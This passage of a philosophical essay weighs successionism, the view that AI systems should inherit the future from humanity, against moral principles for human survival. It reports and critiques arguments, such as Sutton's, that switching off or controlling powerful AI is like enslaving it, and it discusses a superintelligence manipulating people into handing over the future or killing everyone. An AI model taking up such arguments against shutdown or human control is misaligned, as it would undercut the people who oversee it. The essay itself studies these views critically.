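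Family life supports these readers. Parents love an adopted daughter no less for lacking their genes, so Hanson is right that DNA is not essential. But they would also go on loving her if she rejected everything they had taught her, so she does not need to inherit their culture either. A sperm donor may have fifty biological children he has never met, and hardly anyone thinks he should divide his house among them instead of leaving it to the son he brought up. A history of care is what matters in these cases, and descent often brings one but does not guarantee it. People might develop such a history with artificial minds, and the philosopher John Danaher has argued that creating artificial offspring could add meaning to human lives. But neither possibility makes every AI system that has learned from human writing our child.

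Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) uses the phrase "rightful heir" to describe how successionists see AI. The phrase implies a claim to property as well as a family tie, but an heir ordinarily inherits only what the dead person owned, and only after that person dies. Even if the most advanced AI systems were the children of the few companies that build them, they would have no better claim to a Peruvian farmer's land than the founders' human children have.

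Another problem with Hanson's appeal to evolved habits is that a habit can have helped our ancestors reproduce without being a good guide to action. Evolution probably also favoured hostility to strangers, but few people think that is a reason to be hostile. Habits can also misfire. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own eggs out of the nest, because its open beak and begging calls trigger the same behaviour as her own young would. Hanson can answer that the cuckoo inherits nothing from the warbler, whereas AI systems inherit a great deal from us, but the warbler would still have been better off with a less indulgent habit.

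The same difficulty affects Hanson's opponents. People's preference for human children also evolved, so anyone who dismisses his argument because it appeals to an evolved habit cannot treat that preference as self-justifying. They need to explain why, on reflection, they endorse the preference but not the habit.

### Sutton on what will happen and what would be good

Sutton, the Turing Award winner, relies less on descent than on where history seems to be heading. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for the inevitability of succession in four steps:

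1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all of this, but the first and last steps are open to doubt. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so they might restrict AI without a world government, although they would be giving up far more. Intelligence has given humans power over chimpanzees, but the cleverest people seldom run their countries, and an artificial mind might not want power. Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because he predicts succession either to AI or to humans who have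 augmented themselves with it, and in the second case humanity might not end.

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so its inevitability would not be a reason to welcome it. Yet in *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, he treats inevitability as a reason, describing AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". Even if succession is inevitable, humans may be able to delay it for centuries or influence what kind of minds succeed them.

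Sutton gives several reasons for approving of AI successors. He told Patel that understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science, and that humanity's record is poor enough to justify being open to change. He also invited people to set aside their human perspective and look at the history of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which reproduces without understanding how it works. Living things are now producing designed minds that can design others. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports his claim that creating such machines is part of humanity's role in the universe.

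However, nobody assigned humanity that role, and a later stage need not be a better one. Astronomers expect the stars to burn out eventually, which will be a major transition, but it would be odd to take pride in hastening it. Someone who admires the move from dust to life presumably does so because living things can feel, think or flourish. These are reasons to value minds, including human ones, regardless of the order in which they appear.

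At a conference in Toronto in 2023, Sutton added a moral argument about freedom. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones. People with different goals usually manage to live together, and he thought free AI systems could join them. He made a similar point when he asked Price, whose essay Slashdot excerpts, whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

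If artificial minds have moral status, that is a serious argument against owning them, but it is not a reason to create them, or for humans to die out once they exist. The comparison with children also omits the limits that societies place on everyone. Parents can't switch off their children, but courts can imprison dangerous adults. Children also can't make a million copies of themselves. At the same conference Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, offered the reassurance that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less intelligent ones. The moa, giant flightless birds, are an obvious counterexample. The first settlers of New Zealand hunted them to extinction for food, which didn't require any hatred of the birds.

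Critics often quote a harsher version of Sutton's view. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) calls him a "collaborationist" because he said in a Shanghai talk that people should not resist succession. It also attributes to him the statements that machines would "displace us from existence" and that humans should "bow out" when they can no longer contribute. Those two lines closely match a passage in Moravec's later book *Robot*, so Sutton was probably quoting Moravec. Sutton evidently approved of the passage, but he told Patel two years later that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That condition fits badly with the idea that succession is inevitable, because people can refuse a voluntary change.

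Sutton also told Patel that we can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as something alien and horrifying. If it is a choice, kinship cannot justify handing over the future, because people would need some other reason to see AI systems as kin. Patel replied that kinship would not be enough, since the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed at giving them power. He suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat their children. Such parents don't plan their children's careers, but they take care to make them honest and unwilling to do harm.

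Sutton distrusts even that much planning. He asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future, and warned against feeling entitled to it because "we are here first". This is a fair objection to people who want to fix the values of the next million years, but it has less force against people who want to stay alive. Their claim doesn't depend on having been here first, just as villagers can object to a dam that would flood their homes regardless of whether they reached the valley before the engineers.

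### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella considers two traits essential to a worthy successor, so his supporters can reject any successor that lacks either. A worthy successor must be conscious, since otherwise nothing it did would matter to it. It must also have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience and value. Biologists use the word more narrowly, for a living cell's ability to maintain itself.

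These requirements also give Faggella a reason to oppose most ways of replacing humanity. An unconscious system that killed everyone and then covered the planet with factories would meet neither requirement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes him as explicitly opposed to human torment and destruction, though open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as we know it. Wired quoted him in June 2025 as saying that his group favoured slowing progress towards human-level AI, if anything. He might therefore support the same restrictions as someone who wants humans to survive indefinitely, but the two would disagree about whether to lift those restrictions once a worthy successor appeared.

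Wired was reporting on the first of Faggella's two symposia that year, held in a San Francisco mansion. Ginevra Davis, a writer, argued there that people may be unable to translate human values into software. She proposed "cosmic alignment", which means building AI that looks for more universal values that nobody has yet discovered. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that building AI without understanding consciousness is a gamble, because people might enslave something that can suffer or trust something that cannot. His warning also applies to Faggella's project, since nobody can yet test whether a candidate successor is conscious.

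The second symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September. Vox reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that advise the US government. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed. Faggella described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that now carries it. He asked why we should not let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and produce forms of value we cannot imagine.

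One torch can light another without going out, so the metaphor supports creating conscious machines but not replacing humans with them. Faggella's test is whether people would gladly hand over the future. But a superintelligence could manipulate or flatter them into it, so their gladness would be poor evidence that it deserved to replace them. Faggella could require informed approval, but people would then have to understand a mind much greater than their own, and their best adviser might be that mind itself.

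### Measuring the good

Some successionists look for a standard that does not depend on human approval. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Vox describes him as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Others propose complexity as the standard, because brains, languages and rainforests are all complex. Such a measure would let anyone compare a human future with an artificial one without favouring either, but it gives the highest scores to things that nobody values.

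The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million coin flips, written as zeros and ones, almost always have close to the highest possible complexity. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs more than ten bits shorter than *n*, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. An English novel is full of patterns, so ordinary software can shrink it to about a quarter of its size. By this measure, a hard disk full of coin flips is worth more than the same disk full of novels.

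Measures from physics do no better. Entropy, roughly the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, is high when a gas has spread evenly through its container. Its opposite, negentropy, measures how far a system falls short of its maximum entropy, and is high for a perfect crystal at absolute zero. Neither the gas nor the crystal is a plausible heir to humanity. Intelligence is also inadequate if it means the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, because a system that was very good at filling the galaxy with copies of one spreadsheet would score highly, whether or not that goal was worth achieving or anyone was there to enjoy the result.

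Successionists can reply that they never meant to maximise a number, and that complexity is only a sign of what they value. That is more sensible, but the measure was attractive because it seemed independent of what people already value, and this reply gives that up. People came to admire complexity by looking at things they already valued, such as brains and rainforests. When the measure conflicts with their judgement of what is valuable, as it does with the coin flips, the sensible response is to trust the judgement and drop the measure.

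Faggella uses the term "potentia" for the whole range of powers by which living things survive and act. He also requires consciousness, which rules out random noise. But this leaves open which conscious powers are worth having. If they are the ones that make life go better for the beings who have them, his case becomes an argument about welfare like Shiller's, and depends on limited resources in the same way.

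Defenders of humanity have no formula for what is valuable either, since nobody can define love or happiness precisely enough to be sure that a machine maximising it wouldn't leave out something important. People still recognise that some lives are better than others, and successionists are entitled to rely on such judgements too. Someone who had known an artificial mind for thirty years might sincerely conclude, without measuring anything, that it was kinder and wiser than any human being.

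## Whether general moral principles favour human survival

Someone could admire an artificial mind more than any human being and still think it wrong for that mind to replace humanity. They might argue that morality forbids this, whatever the mind is like. Several well-known moral principles could support them. The questions for each principle are whether it rules out killing everyone, whether it rules out humanity ending because people freely choose to stop having children, and whether its verdicts stay the same if "humans" is replaced with "any beings with the same morally relevant traits".

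Suppose a few thousand Neanderthals had survived in a remote valley, with minds much like ours. Hardly anyone would think it acceptable to kill them because they belonged to another species. The rule against killing people therefore covers them too, which suggests that it protects humans because they think, feel and make plans, not because they are *Homo sapiens*. Such a rule can protect every living person, but it gives no reason to prefer a future with humans to one with other beings who have the same traits.

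### Torres on what the last death adds

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, sorts views about it into three groups. Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. On an equivalence view, these harms of going extinct are the only bad thing about extinction. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad, because the world then lacks future happiness, science or moral agents. On a pro-extinctionist view, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, even if going extinct is terrible.

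On all three views, a week-long catastrophe gets worse as more people die, and the views differ only once the last person dies. At that point, the catastrophe becomes no worse on the equivalence view, much worse on the further-loss view, and less bad on the pro-extinctionist view.

In 2025 Torres applied this division to a hypothetical case in which a superintelligence kills everyone within a week, by means that humans cannot understand. Torres is sceptical that this will happen and uses the case only to compare the views. An equivalence theorist would consider it the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have as many victims, but not a special kind of wrong. Torres, who leans towards this view, adds that the victims might suffer in an unusual way, because they could not comfort one another with the usual reassurance that it isn't the end of the world.

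Further-loss theorists think the deaths are only part of what makes extinction bad, and many think they are the smaller part. Those who count artificial descendants as human, as Greaves and MacAskill do, might call the killing an appalling crime but not human extinction. Most pro-extinctionists would also condemn the killing, but would think the world was better afterwards.

Pro-extinctionists do not necessarily support successionism. The best-known pro-extinctionist, David Benatar, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. An empty world therefore contains something good and nothing bad, while an inhabited one contains both good and bad. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen quotes Benatar's conclusion that it would be better if there were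 no more people, or any other conscious life. This includes conscious artificial minds, so Benatar's argument would rule out building the happy successors that Shiller recommends. It also implies that it would be better not to start a life that was entirely joyful except for one stubbed toe. Most people take this as a sign that one of the premises is wrong.

### Principles that protect people who exist

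Killing everyone would violate the rights of 8 billion people, and on most accounts it would also harm them. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death does not harm the person who dies, because while they exist they are not dead, and once they are dead they no longer exist. If he was right, a superintelligence that killed everyone instantly and without warning would harm nobody. The usual reply is that death deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had, just as stealing a cheque from the post harms the intended recipient even if they never find out. Someone who believes in rights can condemn the killing without settling whether death harms the person who dies, because an act can violate someone's rights without harming them, as when a person secretly reads a friend's diary and nothing bad comes of it.

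People violate nobody's rights by having no more children. A duty to keep the species going would be a greater threat to rights, since somebody would have to bear the children. The same holds if artificial minds replaced humans, because artificial minds with the relevant traits would acquire a right to life and humans would keep theirs.

In 1967 the philosopher Jan Narveson reached a similar conclusion from utilitarian premises. He thought that people should promote happiness, but that they owe this only to people who exist or will exist in any case. Although killing everyone would make existing people far worse off, never being conceived makes nobody worse off, so Narveson held that people have no obligation to perpetuate the species.

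Narveson's principle protects people less securely than rights do, because it still adds up gains and losses. If a superintelligence already existed, its happiness would count too, so letting it take everything might produce the greatest net gain, as with Nozick's utility monster. Before anyone builds it, the principle supports Agar's advice not to, since the superintelligence would lose nothing by never existing. Anyone who relies on the principle to protect humanity therefore has to act before the superintelligence exists.

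A view like Narveson's may even favour extinction. Most people think it wrong to conceive a child who is certain to have a short life full of agony, and Narveson agreed. But if miserable lives count against having children and happy lives don't count in favour, a possible child's prospects can only be a reason not to have it. About 130 million babies are born each year. If one in a thousand has a life so bad that it would have been better not to start it, that makes 130,000 such lives a year, and on this view the happiness of the other children cannot make up for them. Only the interests of people who already exist, such as parents who want a family, can outweigh them.

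The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism does not add up benefits and harms across people. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person may object to a principle only because of how it would affect them. In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test to four reasons for thinking human extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, bring existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepted only the last two, because neither a civilisation nor a person who never exists can object to a principle. On her account, a principle that permitted extinction would be acceptable if it had no bad effects on living people against their will.

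Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism excludes people who might never exist. They draw on Parfit's argument that getting a good life can benefit a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. If so, possible people might have what they call an "existential" claim to come into the world. This reply supports the case for artificial minds at least as much as the case for future humans, because possible artificial people would have the same claim and designers could make far more of them. It is also hard to say whom a couple wrongs by stopping at two children, since the third never exists.

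### Counting everyone who might live

Sidgwick's view that universal celibacy would be a terrible crime makes sense only if people who will never exist count. Universal celibacy would mean no future people, whereas one person's celibacy barely affects the future population. In 1984 Parfit made a similar point by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, though he thought most people held the opposite view.

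Simple arithmetic supports him if all future lives count. With today's population, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and leaves 80 million to rebuild. The second kills those 80 million as well, and prevents the lives of everyone who would have descended from them. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 how many people that might be. If the population stays at about 5 billion, people live for 100 years on average and humanity lasts another 10 million years, the number of future lives is

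5 billion × 10,000,000 / 100 = 500 trillion.

That is more than 60,000 times the death toll of the first war. On the total view, the loss is so large that it matters little whether people die out by violence or by choice.

The total view counts the well-being of artificial minds as well as that of humans, so it can favour replacing humans with them. If enough artificial minds lived better lives in our place, ending the human species, which Sidgwick called a crime, would become what Shiller called the good and decent thing to do. The total view still gives humans a very strong reason to prevent an empty future, but no reason to insist that humans be the ones living in it.

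The total view also gives odd answers about human futures. The philosopher Owen Clifton points out that failing to postpone extinction seems terrible if it deprives us of a utopia but not if it deprives us of a dystopia, even though the dystopia may contain more happiness. Suppose the utopia would have 10 billion people with a well-being of 10 each, a total of 100 billion. A crowded tyranny might have a trillion people with a well-being of 0.2 each, a total of 200 billion. On the total view, people should regret losing the tyranny twice as much.

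Humanity's total may also not be positive once animals count. Mogensen cites Paul Taylor's remark that, from the standpoint of all living things, human extinction would most likely meet with a hearty "Good riddance!" He also cites the philosopher Todd May, who argues that we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably torment more. Humans slaughter roughly ten land animals a year for every person alive. Anyone who gives those animals' suffering much weight can welcome a long human future only if they expect people to treat animals better. Artificial minds would have no use for meat, although they might treat animals badly for other reasons.

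### Reason and responsibility

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat the humanity in every person as an end, and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to reason and set goals, and he thought the moral law applied to all rational beings, whatever their species. He also thought that persons have a dignity that nothing else can replace. Someone who killed people to make room for better beings would be treating them as replaceable. It follows that a superintelligence could not justify killing humans on the grounds that it reasoned better than they did.

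It is less clear what Kant's principle implies about an extinction that people freely choose. Respecting the people who exist does not seem to require producing more of them. Kant's other famous test, that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow, seems to offer more support for survival, because humanity would die out if everyone refused to have children. But this does not show that each person must have them. If everyone became a dentist, there would soon be no food, yet dentistry is not immoral. The dentist's actual rule is to fill teeth as long as enough other people grow food, and someone without children can live by a similar rule. That defence fails if everyone refuses, but it is still hard to say whom they have wronged.

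Another idea in the same tradition is that rational activity is valuable, so the world loses something when it stops. Given the problems with the utilitarian answer, Clifton considers whether this explains why extinction is bad. It might explain why losing a utopia, where people freely pursue worthwhile aims, is worse than losing a tyranny with more happiness. However, a superintelligence that proved theorems and governed fairly would also engage in a great deal of rational activity. If only reasoning counts, the superintelligence might not need to be conscious, and few people would be satisfied with a universe full of excellent reasoning that nobody experienced.

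Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in 1979 that modern technology called for a new imperative forbidding people to destroy the future possibility of genuinely human life. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for what they do, and he called them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". His imperative forbids voluntary extinction as firmly as violent extinction, since either would leave nobody who could act rightly or wrongly.

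A sceptic can ask why it matters whether anyone exists to act rightly. Responsibility might be valuable only as a remedy for problems, just as a town needs firefighters only because it has fires. Nobody would start fires to keep firefighters in work. A defender of Jonas has to say that a world is better simply because someone in it can answer for their actions.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that if humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people, the two values will sometimes conflict, and that views of this kind have no plausible way to resolve the conflict. Suppose that the last moral agents would be a few hundred people in constant pain. It seems cruel to say that they should have children to keep morality going. But if welfare always takes priority, the additional value makes very little difference to what people should do. Fanciullo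 concludes that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. His opponents could look for a middle position, since people often weigh unlike things without a formula, as when a parish decides how much to spend on restoring its church and how much to give to the poor.

Jonas wrote about human life, but his reason for preserving it was that humans are capable of responsibility. An artificial mind that understood its duties and answered for breaking them would have this capacity too, so morality could survive without humans. Jonas might have doubted that a machine could qualify, because he thought that only an organism that must work to stay alive could have something at stake in the world. That requirement would exclude today's computers, but perhaps not every possible artificial mind. If some did qualify, his imperative would no longer forbid even killing every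 human, and the objection to that would have to rest on people's rights.

### Debts to the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, argue that extinction could also wrong people who are already dead. They start from supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond what duty requires. On their Unfinished Business Account, if someone makes a great sacrifice in performing such an act, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, then failing to promote that good wrongs her. Suppose a woman gives up her own career to pay for her nephew's medical training. If he qualifies and then can't be bothered to treat anyone, he wrongs his aunt. Many people have made much greater sacrifices, in wars and epidemics, partly for the sake of later generations. If humanity ends, some of the good they made possible will never come about. This counts against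 killing everyone, and also against an extinction that everyone alive would freely choose and welcome.

Finneron-Burns criticised their argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She found it unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. If a soldier died fighting Hitler and so helped to win decades of freedom for western Europe, one could say that Europeans have already realised the benefit, or that they must go on realising it for as long as they can. She also objected that the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence is an important benefit. If it is not, people who are never born do not miss out on any benefit of the soldier's sacrifice.

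Kaczmarek and Beard have defended their account against these criticisms, but even if they are right, a debt to the dead must have limits. The living never asked for the sacrifices, and the dead cannot release them from the debt. It would be strange if a woman in 2100 had to bear a child she did not want because a soldier had died in 1944. Gratitude can give her a reason to consider having the child, but her other reasons may outweigh it.

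Substitution gives a mixed result here. The principle is general, since Neanderthals whose parents had died to save them would have owed their parents something too. But what the living owe depends on what the dead hoped to achieve, and much of that was specifically human. A doctor who died while testing a malaria vaccine on herself wanted to stop children dying of malaria because she wanted them to live. Human extinction would end those deaths but defeat her purpose, and artificial minds could not fulfil it for her. A mathematician who ruined her health over an unfinished proof, however, might be glad for anyone to complete it.

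Much the same is true of the tasks that other writers think humanity should survive to finish, such as developing a complete scientific theory or achieving world peace. A superintelligence might complete the theory sooner than we would. Peace among humans requires humans, but the goal of achieving it gives humanity a reason to survive only until it is achieved.

### Lenman on the date of extinction

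Humanity will presumably end one day, so the practical question is whether a later end is better. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity disappears. In his view, people's reasons to care are local and personal. People want others to come after them and think about them and their work, as parents want to leave behind something they value. Lenman regards this desire as a virtuous part of an ethical life. It can also become pathological, as when people insist on having children whatever the children are likely to suffer, so other reasons can outweigh it.

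Humanity must end some time, but when it ends can still matter. Everyone dies, but it is usually worse to die at twenty than at eighty. A defender of Lenman can answer that a person who dies at twenty loses sixty years, whereas once the last human has died, the missing centuries are a loss to nobody.

Believers in the total view will say that a later end is better because more people get to live, but on their view, as on Lenman's, the date does not matter in itself. Suppose one human history has 10 billion people in each of 10 centuries, and another has 1 billion in each of 100 centuries. If everyone lives for one century and all the lives are equally good, each history contains 100 billion lives, and the total view ranks the two equal even though the second lasts ten times as long. Believers in the total view disagree with Lenman about whether additional good lives make the world better.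 Sidgwick and Narveson disagree about the same question. Jonas has a more direct reply to Lenman, because if the world is better for containing moral agents, it may also be better for containing them longer.

Trisel (2004) raises a related doubt. We want the people we love to live on because we know them and sympathise with their hopes, but it is less clear why we should care whether remote generations, whom we will never know, come to exist. Trisel discusses an answer from the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who thinks that people have a basic need, which he calls self-transcendence, to care for a future beyond their own lifetimes. If he is right, living people have a reason to want humanity to continue, but a neutral observer has one only insofar as the observer cares about the needs of living people.

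### Whether any principle protects humans as such

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns discusses the biological definition, on which humanity becomes extinct when its last member dies, as the dodo did. She thinks philosophers often mean something else by the word, partly because they build their reasons for valuing humanity into its definition. For example, a definition based on the capacity to reason would include artificial reasoners.

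The substitution can also be reversed, keeping the species and removing the traits. Suppose that over a million years our descendants became placid creatures with no language, no plans and no sense of right and wrong, whom biologists would still classify as *Homo sapiens*. Kant and Jonas would have lost what they wanted to protect, and so would most of the people who made sacrifices for posterity. A believer in the total view might be content if the creatures were happy enough. None of them would be reassured that the creatures still belonged to our species.

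The principles can still favour humans indirectly, for example through consent. As long as some people want children and have a right to have them, stopping them would violate that right, even if a majority voted for it. A minority who kept having enough children could therefore continue the species. But respecting consent does not guarantee survival. If births stay below replacement level, the population eventually disappears, even if some couples still have children and nobody is coerced.

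General moral principles can also favour human survival for the sake of people now alive. Many of them want grandchildren, or have started work that others will have to finish, and would be miserable if they learned that theirs was the last generation. Narveson and Finneron-Burns can both count this against extinction. Today's grandchildren will probably want grandchildren too, so each generation in turn has a reason not to be the last. But this reason depends on each generation having that desire. If the people of 2200 were happy to leave everything to artificial heirs, neither Narveson's principle nor contractualism would give them a reason to want human ones.

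Uncertainty about other minds supports human survival in a different way. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce experience, and has good reason to think that other people's brains, which work in the same way, produce it too. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that a human life is worth 1 and an artificial life is worth 3. If artificial minds have a probability *q* of being conscious, and their lives are worth nothing when they are not, the expected value of an artificial life is 3*q*. Replacing humans one for one then has the higher expected value only if

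3*q* > 1, or *q* > 1/3.

Uncertainty about whether superintelligent successors would be conscious is a good reason to keep humans for as long as the uncertainty lasts. If the choice had to be made now, someone who puts the probability that they would be conscious at one in five should keep the humans, while someone who puts it at one in two apparently should not. But we could also wait for better evidence. If the future could last 10 million years, waiting a century would use up about a thousandth of one per cent of it, which is worth losing to avoid a future in which nobody feels anything. A conscious superintelligence might not share this reason for keeping humans, since it would be sure of its own experience and could reasonably wonder about ours.

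The table gives the verdict of each principle on its own, without these indirect reasons.

| Principle | Rules out killing everyone? | Rules out a freely chosen end? | Same verdicts for any beings with the same traits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and the harm of death | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narveson's utilitarianism | Yes, unless other existing beings gain more | No | Yes |
| Contractualism | Yes | No, if it imposes nothing bad on living people | Yes |
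| Total view | Yes, unless good enough lives follow | Yes, unless good enough lives follow | Yes |
| Kantian respect | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Jonas's imperative | Yes, unless other responsible beings remain | Yes, unless other responsible beings remain | Yes, if artificial minds can be responsible |
| Duties to the dead | Yes | It gives a reason against, which others may outweigh | Partly, since some of the dead hoped for human descendants |

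## The argument that humanity is valuable in itself and cannot be replaced

General moral principles protect people because of traits such as reason or the capacity for happiness, which other beings could share. But people also value some things as the particular things they are. A widow who loses her wedding ring is not consoled by a finer one from her insurer. Several philosophers think humanity is valuable for its own sake and just as hard to replace. If they are right, humanity's disappearance would be a loss even if something equally good or better took its place, and even if nobody died early or against their will.

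### Keeping a valuable thing and maximising value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Oxford Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when people could replace them with something of greater value. He called this bias conservatism, but he did not mean a political programme. One of his examples is a fine statue that somebody destroys to make a slightly better one. If the old statue has an aesthetic value of 10 and the new one 11, someone who wants the world to contain as much beauty as possible should be pleased with the exchange. Cohen thought that this person had mistreated the old statue by regarding it as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". He accepted that conservatives give up some value in order to keep things that have it.

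Cohen also liked to cite All Souls, his Oxford college, which has no undergraduates. Its fellows could agree that a college full of students would do more good, and still have a reason to keep All Souls as it is. However, he did not want to preserve everything valuable, because some valuable things, such as bonfires and shooting stars, burn out by nature.

People may value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, as with the statue, or for its special relation to them, as with the ring. Cohen thought both attitudes were reasonable. If humanity is valuable in the way the statue is, even an artificial mind has a reason to preserve it. If it is valuable only in the way the ring is, the reason is agent-relative and applies only to humans.

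Cohen added that people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit themselves. Shiller's plan to build minds without human failings is an extreme refusal to accept what is given. But doctors do this too, so Cohen's idea needs limits. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) ask whether his conservatism raises a new challenge to human enhancement technologies. If it does, his conservatism counts against redesigning people as well as replacing them, though a redesign might preserve much more than replacement would.

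Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, doubts that respect for a valuable thing always requires keeping it. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, yet nobody has a reason to prolong it when a slightly better one is available. Someone who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses but acquires another that is equally valuable in the same way may also have little to regret. So defenders of humanity have to show both that it has final value and that it is more like a statue or a friend than a pleasant sensation.

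### Frick on sustaining humanity

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity lasts. One is that people should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal. The other, which Frick defends, is that humanity itself has final value, and that the appropriate response to that value is to sustain humanity into the future. He compares humanity in this respect to wonders of nature.

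Sustaining something is different from producing as much of it as possible. People who value giant pandas want there to be pandas in a thousand years, but they do not think ten million pandas would be ten times better than one million. Humanity survives whether there are 4 billion people or 8 billion, so Frick's reason to prevent extinction does not imply a duty to have large families. Frick's view also explains what could be regrettable about extinction through voluntary childlessness. If everyone in a town freely agreed to let its medieval cathedral collapse, they might violate nobody's rights, but something valuable would still be lost. On Frick's view, a trillion happy artificial minds would not make up for the end of humanity, just as a trillion happy bears of other species would not make up for the loss of the panda.

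Frick's approach suits people who hold the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. But the philosopher John Broome has objected that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real harms. Suppose a couple could have a child with a well-being of 5 or give the same child a well-being of 6. The life at 6 is better, so the two cannot both be exactly as good as having no child. If both are neutral, "neutral" has to mean that neither can be ranked against having no child. Now suppose that raising the child's well-being from 5 to 6 lowers a neighbour's by 1. The child's gain balances the neighbour's loss, so this outcome is as good as the child at 5 with the neighbour unharmed. It therefore cannot be ranked against having no child either, which means that adding a supposedly neutral life and harming the neighbour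 is no worse than doing neither.

Extinction changes the number of future lives so much that greedy neutrality could cancel out the badness of even 8 billion deaths, leaving extinction no worse overall than survival. Adding the loss of humanity's final value may not help, because neutrality could cancel that out too. A defender of Frick's conclusion can avoid the problem by denying that every reason comes from ranking whole outcomes. For example, a curator has a reason to look after a painting without first working out which possible state of the world is best.

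The comparison with nature shows what kind of value humanity might have, but a sceptic can still doubt that it has any. Humans have built both hospitals and death camps. Most people will judge that such a species is worth sustaining for its own sake, but pointing out that people value canyons in this way will not persuade someone who disagrees.

### Thirty days after your death

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, begins from what people already care about. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one dies.

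He expects that most people would feel "profound dismay", partly because valuing something is so closely connected with wanting it to last. He thinks few would be indifferent just because they would not be alive to see it happen, so they must care about more than their own experiences. Few would weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and misery before deciding whether to be upset, and he infers that people do not care only about which outcome is best.

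The news would also affect how people lived. Cancer research might seem pointless, because a cure may be decades away and even an immediate cure would help people only for a short time. Much political activism and many building projects might seem pointless too, for similar reasons, and people would have less reason to start families. Yet medical researchers happily work towards cures that they do not expect to live to see, so their own deaths do not undermine the work in the way that everyone else's would. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of others matters more to us than our own, because other things matter to us only if humanity continues.

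The asteroid would kill readers' children and friends, which might explain most of the dismay. Scheffler therefore considers a second case in which all humans become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, but no later generations will follow. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his assumption that this would still produce widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". If so, people care whether strangers will be born after them. This concern resembles the need for self-transcendence that Partridge described, but Scheffler adds that people's present projects depend on there being future generations.

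These are predictions about how people would react, and Scheffler admits that nobody can verify them. Hiller also argues that it is fallacious to infer from them that later generations matter more to us than our own survival. The inference certainly has a gap. A reader might give up on a detective novel on learning that the last chapter was missing, but it does not follow that the last chapter matters more than the rest of the book. Scheffler's examples better support the weaker conclusion that much of what people do would lose its point if humanity were about to end.

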